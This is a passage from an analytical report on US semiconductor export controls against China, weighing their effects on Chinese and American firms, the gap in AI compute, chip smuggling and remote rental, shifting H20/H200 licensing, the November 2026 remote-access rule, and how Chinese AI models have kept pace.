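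- Albertson, Howard and Sarzosa (2026), in *Effects of U.S. Export Controls on Chinese Firms*, examined 149 listed firms. Revenue fell by 58% and employment by 33% relative to similar firms, although there was no significant effect on solvency. The sample leaves out firms with less than three years of data after listing, so it probably misses some of the worst cases.

Albertson and colleagues also cite four studies that found more innovation among firms on the Entity List, so the question isn't settled. Part of the disagreement may come from differences between the policies. The 2007 rule restricted particular goods, whereas the Entity List can cut a company off from nearly everything American, including the people it works with.

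The findings on suppliers are more consistent. Cao and colleagues found a modest rise in patenting in the fields that supply technology to the sanctioned ones, and Liu and colleagues found a much larger rise among domestic suppliers. So a ban seems to hurt many of the companies it targets while helping the Chinese firms that sell them replacements. The same controls can therefore hurt SMIC and benefit Naura, which is roughly consistent with the captive-market argument.

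None of these studies isolates chipmaking tools after October 2022. A closer test would compare tools that the controls cover with tools they don't, before and after the rules took effect. Even this would be hard to interpret, because Washington deliberately restricted the machines China was least able to make.

### What American companies lost

ITIF estimates that American companies lost at least $33 billion in sales to Huawei between 2021 and 2024. The study concerns the controls on Huawei that began in 2019, so it provides little evidence about the cost of the October 2022 rules.

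ITIF compares what Huawei probably bought from American suppliers with what it might have bought without the controls. Before the controls, Huawei's spending on American suppliers equaled about 33% of its operating costs. For 2021 to 2024, ITIF assumes 15%, which is cautious, since anecdotal evidence suggested 5 to 10%. It makes four estimates by combining two assumptions about Huawei's sales without the controls with two about its purchasing. Sales either follow their actual path or grow at the average rate of five Western technology companies, and Huawei either keeps buying American goods at the old rate or phases them out by 2027.

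The total is plausible, since it comes to about $8 billion a year and Huawei says it spent $11 billion on American suppliers in 2018. But ITIF puts that $11 billion at over 36% of Huawei's operating costs, which implies costs of only about $30 billion in a year when its revenue was above $100 billion. ITIF's cost figure therefore seems to include Huawei's research staff but leave out most of what it spends on components. If so, Huawei's heavier research spending after the controls would increase the estimated loss. The method also doesn't subtract what other American companies gained, such as Apple's extra iPhone sales.

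Crosignani and colleagues studied a wider group of American suppliers and found that the controls reduced their market value by $130 billion. The companies struggled to find other customers. This figure reflects investors' expectations of future earnings, so it can't be added to ITIF's figure.

The backfire argument also depends on the lost revenue reducing American research. ITIF says this happened at Teradyne, whose research spending fell in real terms while Advantest's rose by about half. CSIS's *Did U.S. Semiconductor Export Controls Harm Innovation?* compared affected and unaffected companies among thirty large chip firms, and *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) reports that the study found no negative effect on innovation. On this evidence, the controls have cost American companies a lot of money but have not yet done general damage to their research.

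Tom's Hardware reports that Nvidia's share of AI chip sales in China fell from 95% before the bans to "zero percent". That is hard to reconcile with a TrendForce projection, cited by CSIS, that Chinese suppliers would have only half the market in 2026, though smuggled chips may explain some of the difference. The US controls started Nvidia's decline, but Beijing has prolonged it by telling companies to buy Chinese chips even after the US agreed to license the H200. Chinese AI chip designers therefore have a captive market that might stay closed to American suppliers even if the US lifted its controls.

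### What China still buys abroad

The 2015 plan aimed for Chinese firms to supply 70% of the country's chips by the end of 2025. CSIS puts the actual figure at about 30%. An industry can grow faster because of controls and still be far from self-sufficient. In 2026, the remaining gaps were mostly in the products that are hardest to make.

Lithography is the largest gap in China's self-sufficiency. A state-owned company in Shanghai has begun producing immersion DUV machines, the type SMIC uses for its 7nm process. Citing Reuters, 박 (2026) reports in *중국 반도체 '새 장정' 7년…DUV 장비 자립 시동* that the company plans about five machines in 2026 and twenty in 2027, for customers including SMIC and the memory maker CXMT. The machines' speed, precision and yield are still unproven. Bank of America calculated that even if the company meets its 2027 target, ASML would lose only 2.4% of its revenue. A working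 domestic DUV machine would still be important, because it would weaken the threat of cutting off parts and servicing for the foreign ones.

It is less clear how much Chinese chip designers still depend on foreign software. In May 2025, the US government thought this dependence was strong enough to use as leverage and restricted sales of chip-design software to China. It lifted the restriction that July.

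Li (2026) reports in *China's YMTC targets 70% domestic chipmaking tools* that the memory-chip maker YMTC wants 70% of its tools to be Chinese, but its advanced storage chips still depend on foreign equipment. The gap is wider in high-bandwidth memory, the stacked chips that feed data to AI processors. Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron dominate that market, and 박 cites forecasts that CXMT will struggle to mass-produce even the older HBM3 and HBM3E generations within two or three years.

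## Whether the controls have limited China's AI computing power

AI accelerators, the chips that train and run AI models, are of little use without high-bandwidth memory (HBM). On most estimates, Chinese developers have about a fifth or a sixth as much computing power as American ones, and the shortage of HBM is one of several reasons. The US controls probably account for a good part of the gap, though smuggling and renting chips have made it much smaller than Washington intended. Even so, Chinese models seem to be only months behind American ones.

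### Why a phone chip is a poor test

Compute, the total processing power available for AI, depends on how many chips a country has and how well each one performs. CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel* argues that the controls are about AI rather than semiconductors, so compute should be the main measure of whether they work. This fits the official justification from 2022, which cited China's ambition to lead the world in AI.

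Developers of the largest models also need more compute every year. According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* (2025), the compute used in a leading training run (the computation that produces a model) has grown by a factor of 4.2 a year since 2018. At that rate, a developer whose stock of chips only doubles each year quickly falls behind.

The Mate 60 Pro is weak evidence about China's AI computing power. A phone needs one small processor, and Huawei can cover the cost of a poor yield with the price of an expensive phone. Training GPT-4 took about 25,000 accelerators, according to CSIS, and each accelerator is a much larger chip with expensive memory attached. SMIC also makes phone chips and AI chips on the same generation of process, so making phone chips leaves it fewer wafers for AI chips.

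### Huawei's Ascend chips and Nvidia's

Huawei's best AI chip at the end of 2025 was the Ascend 910C. DeepSeek's researchers found that it performed about 60% as well as Nvidia's H100, an older chip. The Council on Foreign Relations calculated that Nvidia's best chips were about five times as powerful as Huawei's, and expected them to be 17 times as powerful by late 2027, based on the two companies' published plans. Huawei planned for its 2026 chips, the Ascend 950 series, to have less raw processing power than the 910C. The Council suggests this may be because SMIC is struggling to make powerful AI chips, or because TSMC had made most of the earlier ones.

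Huawei's stated strategy is to make up for weaker chips by using more of them, but it makes far fewer chips than Nvidia. The US Commerce Department expected China to make 200,000 AI chips in 2025, while people familiar with Huawei's plans spoke of 300,000 to 400,000. SemiAnalysis thought Huawei could produce as many as 1.5 million dies but finish only 200,000 to 300,000 chips, because it lacked enough memory for the rest. Nvidia expected to make four to five million chips.

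The Council used 400,000 as its middle case and estimated that Huawei produced less than 3% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2025 and would produce about 1% as much in 2027. Doubling Huawei's output raises those figures only to about 5% and 2%. The Council wants to keep the controls. Its comparison leaves out other Chinese designers such as Cambricon, but it also leaves out Google's chips, which would add more to the American total than Cambricon's would add to the Chinese total.

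Estimates from 2026 also put Huawei far behind its American competitors. Perry World House's *U.S. Semiconductors and China's AI Military Ambitions* cites reports that Huawei will make 750,000 of its newest AI chips this year, with less than 1% of the computing capacity that its American competitors produce. The research group Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia has 73 times as much usable high-bandwidth memory (HBM) as Huawei in 2026 and gets nearly three times as much compute from each gigabyte. Multiplying the two figures puts Nvidia's output of computing power at a little over 200 times Huawei's.

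By 2028, Epoch expects the memory gap to shrink to 11 times and the advantage per gigabyte to grow to nine times, for a total gap of about 99 times. On these figures, Huawei would be catching up very slowly, whereas the Council expected it to fall further behind. The performance of each chip would also matter more by then, relative to memory. Huawei is counting on LogicFolding to improve performance, but the first Ascend chip to use it isn't due until 2030.

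### How large the overall gap is

The gap in what each country's developers can use is far smaller than the gap in what Huawei and Nvidia make, because China has a large stock of foreign chips. CSIS projected that the United States would have 14.3 million AI accelerators at the end of 2025 and China 4.6 million. By count, the ratio is

14.3 ÷ 4.6 ≈ 3.1.

A count treats every chip as equal. Suppose the average Chinese chip had 60% of the performance of the average American one. This is an assumption, which borrows the result for the 910C and applies it to the whole stock. The compute ratio would then be

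14.3 ÷ (4.6 × 0.6) ≈ 5.2.

At 40% the ratio would be 7.8, and at 80% it would be 3.9.

The 60% is probably too high. About 1.9 million of the 4.6 million chips were H20s and similar chips that Nvidia had weakened for the Chinese market, and an H20 has less than a sixth of the processing power of Nvidia's H200. Another 1.9 million were Huawei's. If those matched the 910C, and the remaining 790,000 older Nvidia chips all matched an H100, all 4.6 million would equal about 2.2 million H100s, or a little under half an H100 per chip. If the average American accelerator was as good as an H100, the ratio would then be about 6.4.

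CSIS's figures were projections that assumed H20 deliveries, which were later interrupted for political reasons. They excluded smuggled chips and foreign data centres.

Some of this gap would exist without the controls. American cloud companies invest about seven times as much in AI data centres as their Chinese competitors. The Council attributes this mainly to the shortage of chips in China, but American companies might have outspent Chinese ones anyway. Before the controls, Nvidia earned 20 to 25% of its revenue in China. The same share of the 4.5 million chips it made in 2025 would be about a million, more than twice Huawei's output that year, and most of them would be much better than Huawei's. Revenue share is only a rough guide to how many chips China would have bought, but it is hard to believe that the controls made no difference.

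### Smuggled, diverted and rented chips

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought the equivalent of 660,000 H100s into China by the end of 2025, about a third of the country's compute. The 90% range is 290,000 to 1.6 million. Epoch starts from public allegations, which add up to nearly 300,000, and adjusts for false allegations and undetected smuggling. This gives about 530,000, which Epoch combines with an estimate of about 700,000 based on the number and size of sellers in China's grey market.

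Two cases make up about nine-tenths of the alleged total: an indictment of employees of the server maker Supermicro, and a case concerning Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company that denies diverting chips. Most of the allegations were unproven when Epoch AI published, so the estimate could still change a lot. Trade statistics offer some separate support. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, whereas Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*.

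Huawei also obtained nearly three million AI chip dies from TSMC in 2023 and 2024, although US rules barred TSMC from making them. Rhodium Group's *Back to the Future* reports that Huawei used two obscure Chinese design firms as proxies. Some of the Ascend chips that looked like proof of Chinese manufacturing therefore contained dies made in Taiwan. The TSMC dies are also why estimates of Huawei's capacity for 2025 ranged from 200,000 chips to more than 700,000. Once Huawei has used up this stock, it will depend on SMIC.

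Renting Nvidia's best chips in data centres abroad was simpler for Chinese companies that could not buy them, and until November 2026 it was generally legal. *The China syndrome threatens America's AI lead even with chip controls* (2026), a ChinaTechNews repost of a Fortune commentary, cites research by the Institute for Progress, a US think tank, which found that remote access supplies a quarter of China's AI compute. Alibaba and ByteDance have trained models in Southeast Asia this way.

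Epoch's estimate covers only chips inside China. Combining the two estimates suggests that smuggled and rented chips supplied about half of the compute Chinese developers had. This figure is rough because the estimates differ in date and method. But the implied total, about 2.5 million H100s, is close to the 2.7 million in ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, which adds up shipments, smuggling, domestic production and foreign cloud access.

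This is the best evidence that Chinese firms can work around the controls, but it is poor evidence of self-sufficiency, since nearly all of these chips are American designs. Smuggling also seems limited in scale. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* says it is unlikely to supply the millions of chips China would need to come significantly closer to the big American cloud companies.

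### From the H20 to the November 2026 rules

US policy on selling chips to China has changed direction several times since 2025. Nvidia designed the H20 chip in late 2023 to comply with that year's tighter rules. It is badly suited to training large models, but its memory makes it good at inference, or running a finished model for users. In April 2025 the Trump administration required a licence to sell the H20 to China, and in July it promised to grant the licences. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, said he wanted Chinese developers to get "addicted" to American technology.

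Beijing itself then restricted H20 imports. The Council on Foreign Relations thinks this was almost certainly a tactic to get better chips. Rhodium wrote in July 2025 that, after three years of controls, Chinese buyers and officials would keep hedging against the next American crackdown whatever Washington offered, which is at least as plausible an explanation.

In December 2025 the administration agreed to let Nvidia sell the much more powerful H200 to approved Chinese customers, with 25% of the revenue going to the US government. The Council warned that three million H200s would give China more compute in 2026 than it could produce domestically before 2028 or 2029. The Fortune commentary reports that the Commerce Department has approved shipments of nearly 900,000 advanced chips to buyers including Alibaba and Tencent.

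In *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* (2026), Graylin cites remarks by Lutnick suggesting that, despite US approval, Nvidia had not yet sold any H200s to China, where companies also needed their own government's permission to buy. Beijing may therefore have limited legal imports more than Washington did for at least part of 2026.

The next American move was to tighten. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) announced a rule to stop companies using data centres in third countries to get around the controls. The bureau is the Commerce Department's export-control office, but the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the rule. It took effect on 19 November 2026. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a law firm's guide, sets out the main changes:

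- Suppliers need a licence to send advanced AI chips to a data centre anywhere if they know that it will provide "significant" compute to companies with headquarters in China.
- "Significant" means a combined processing score above 12 million. An H100 scores about 15,800 on the same scale, so the threshold is about 760 of them.
- Shipments to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand also need a licence, with an exception for companies that have their headquarters in the United States.
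- Data centres that already serve Chinese customers above the threshold have 90 days to get a licence.

The threshold is low compared with the roughly 100,000 chips in the largest training runs that CSIS describes, so strict enforcement would stop Chinese developers from training large models abroad, but the rule is hard to enforce. The Fortune commentary criticises it for controlling hardware and not renting as such, and for depending on what the exporter knows about a data centre's customers. Morrison Foerster reads the rule as also covering later changes in how a data centre uses its chips, which would make that gap narrower than the commentary implies. A bill that would directly control remote access passed the House by 369 votes to 22 in January, but the Senate has not passed it.

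China's foreign ministry called the restrictions "economic coercion" and promised "necessary measures", according to an Al Jazeera explainer that ChinaTechNews reposted as *Bessent vs Lutnick* (2026). The rule is too new to judge by its results, but SemiAnalysis has counted $12.58 billion of AI cloud business delayed or cancelled since the rule appeared, according to the news aggregator AIAIAI.FYI (2026).

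Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*, published on 2 December 2026, estimates what might happen next. Its looser scenario lets Chinese companies rent chips through the big American cloud companies. The stricter one enforces the remote-access rule, stops smuggling and withdraws the H200 licences. In 2027, the American advantage in compute would peak at about 7 times in the looser scenario and reach 12 times in the stricter one. By 2030 much depends on China's own factories:

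| US policy | Advantage in 2030 if Chinese chip output grows slowly | If it grows quickly |
|---|---|---|
| Looser | 5 times | 3 times |
| Stricter | 17 times | 5 times |

Strict controls leave the United States further ahead in each column. But according to the backfire argument, strict controls could themselves move China from the slow column to the fast one. If they did, and looser controls kept China in the slow one, the American advantage in 2030 would be 5 times under either policy. Strict controls would then have given the United States a larger lead for only a few years. Rhodium notes that some people in the debate expect AI to start building its own successors soon, in which case a few years could be decisive. Others, including Nvidia's Jensen Huang, expect more gradual progress, which would make a temporary lead less valuable.

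### How Chinese models have kept up

Chinese models are the critics' best evidence. DeepSeek's R1, released in January 2025, was competitive with leading American models, and many people concluded that restricting chips could not preserve an American lead. Graylin says that the gap between the two countries' best models has narrowed from 12 to 14 months to two or three. He wants narrower controls and gives no method for either figure. He is also presumably comparing released models, which would leave out any that American companies have kept private. Still, even a six-month gap would be small given a fivefold or sixfold difference in compute.

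CSIS argues that a country's total compute matters less than whether at least one developer can gather enough of it in one place. It thinks China can already match training runs of about 100,000 chips, but expects this concentration to stop being enough as the largest runs approach millions of chips around 2030.

Efficiency is the other common explanation. If a developer learns to train an equally good model with a fraction of the chips, a chip ban hurts it less. But Chinese developers usually publish their methods, and Graylin himself expects most of their advances to reach American models quickly. A competitor with the same methods and six times the compute can still run more experiments and serve more users. Efficiency probably helps Chinese developers most in staying close behind, because repeating a result takes fewer resources than getting it first.

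DeepSeek's own statements support the view that chips remain scarce. According to the Council on Foreign Relations, the company has repeatedly called access to compute its biggest constraint, most recently in the December 2025 technical paper for its V3.2 model. Rhodium points out that DeepSeek trained R1 on Nvidia chips that Chinese companies could no longer legally buy, so R1 does not show whether they can do without American hardware. Running a model for millions of people also takes a great deal of compute, even if training it was cheap.

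China's military also appears to want American chips. *US report* (Stan, 2026), a news summary of the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *2026 Annual Report to Congress* (2026), says that the military is trying to get Nvidia's best chips and that the controls are keeping it behind. The military would have less reason to seek Nvidia's chips if Huawei's were good enough and plentiful.

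American companies are adopting Chinese models. In a joint report published on 20 November, two House committees found that these models were already widely used across the US economy because they were cheap, easy to customise and nearly as good as the best (House Homeland Security Committee, 2026). Graylin gives the example of the coding company Cursor, which built one of its models on Kimi K2.5, from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI. In *Two Loops*, Luong (2026) counts more than 100,000 models on Hugging Face, a model-sharing site, that are derived from Alibaba's Qwen.

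This is a commercial success and awkward for Washington, but it is weak evidence that China has enough chips. Most of these models are open-weight, so anyone can download and run them. An American company that does so uses its own chips or rents them from an American cloud provider. A Chinese developer can therefore reach users around the world without having the compute to serve them.

The House report also says that much of China's apparent progress rests on capabilities extracted from American models, for example by training on their answers. Graylin replies that most AI developers do this to one another and that about half of the world's AI researchers come from China. If the report is right, copying is part of the reason Chinese models are only slightly behind American ones, and chip controls do little to prevent it.
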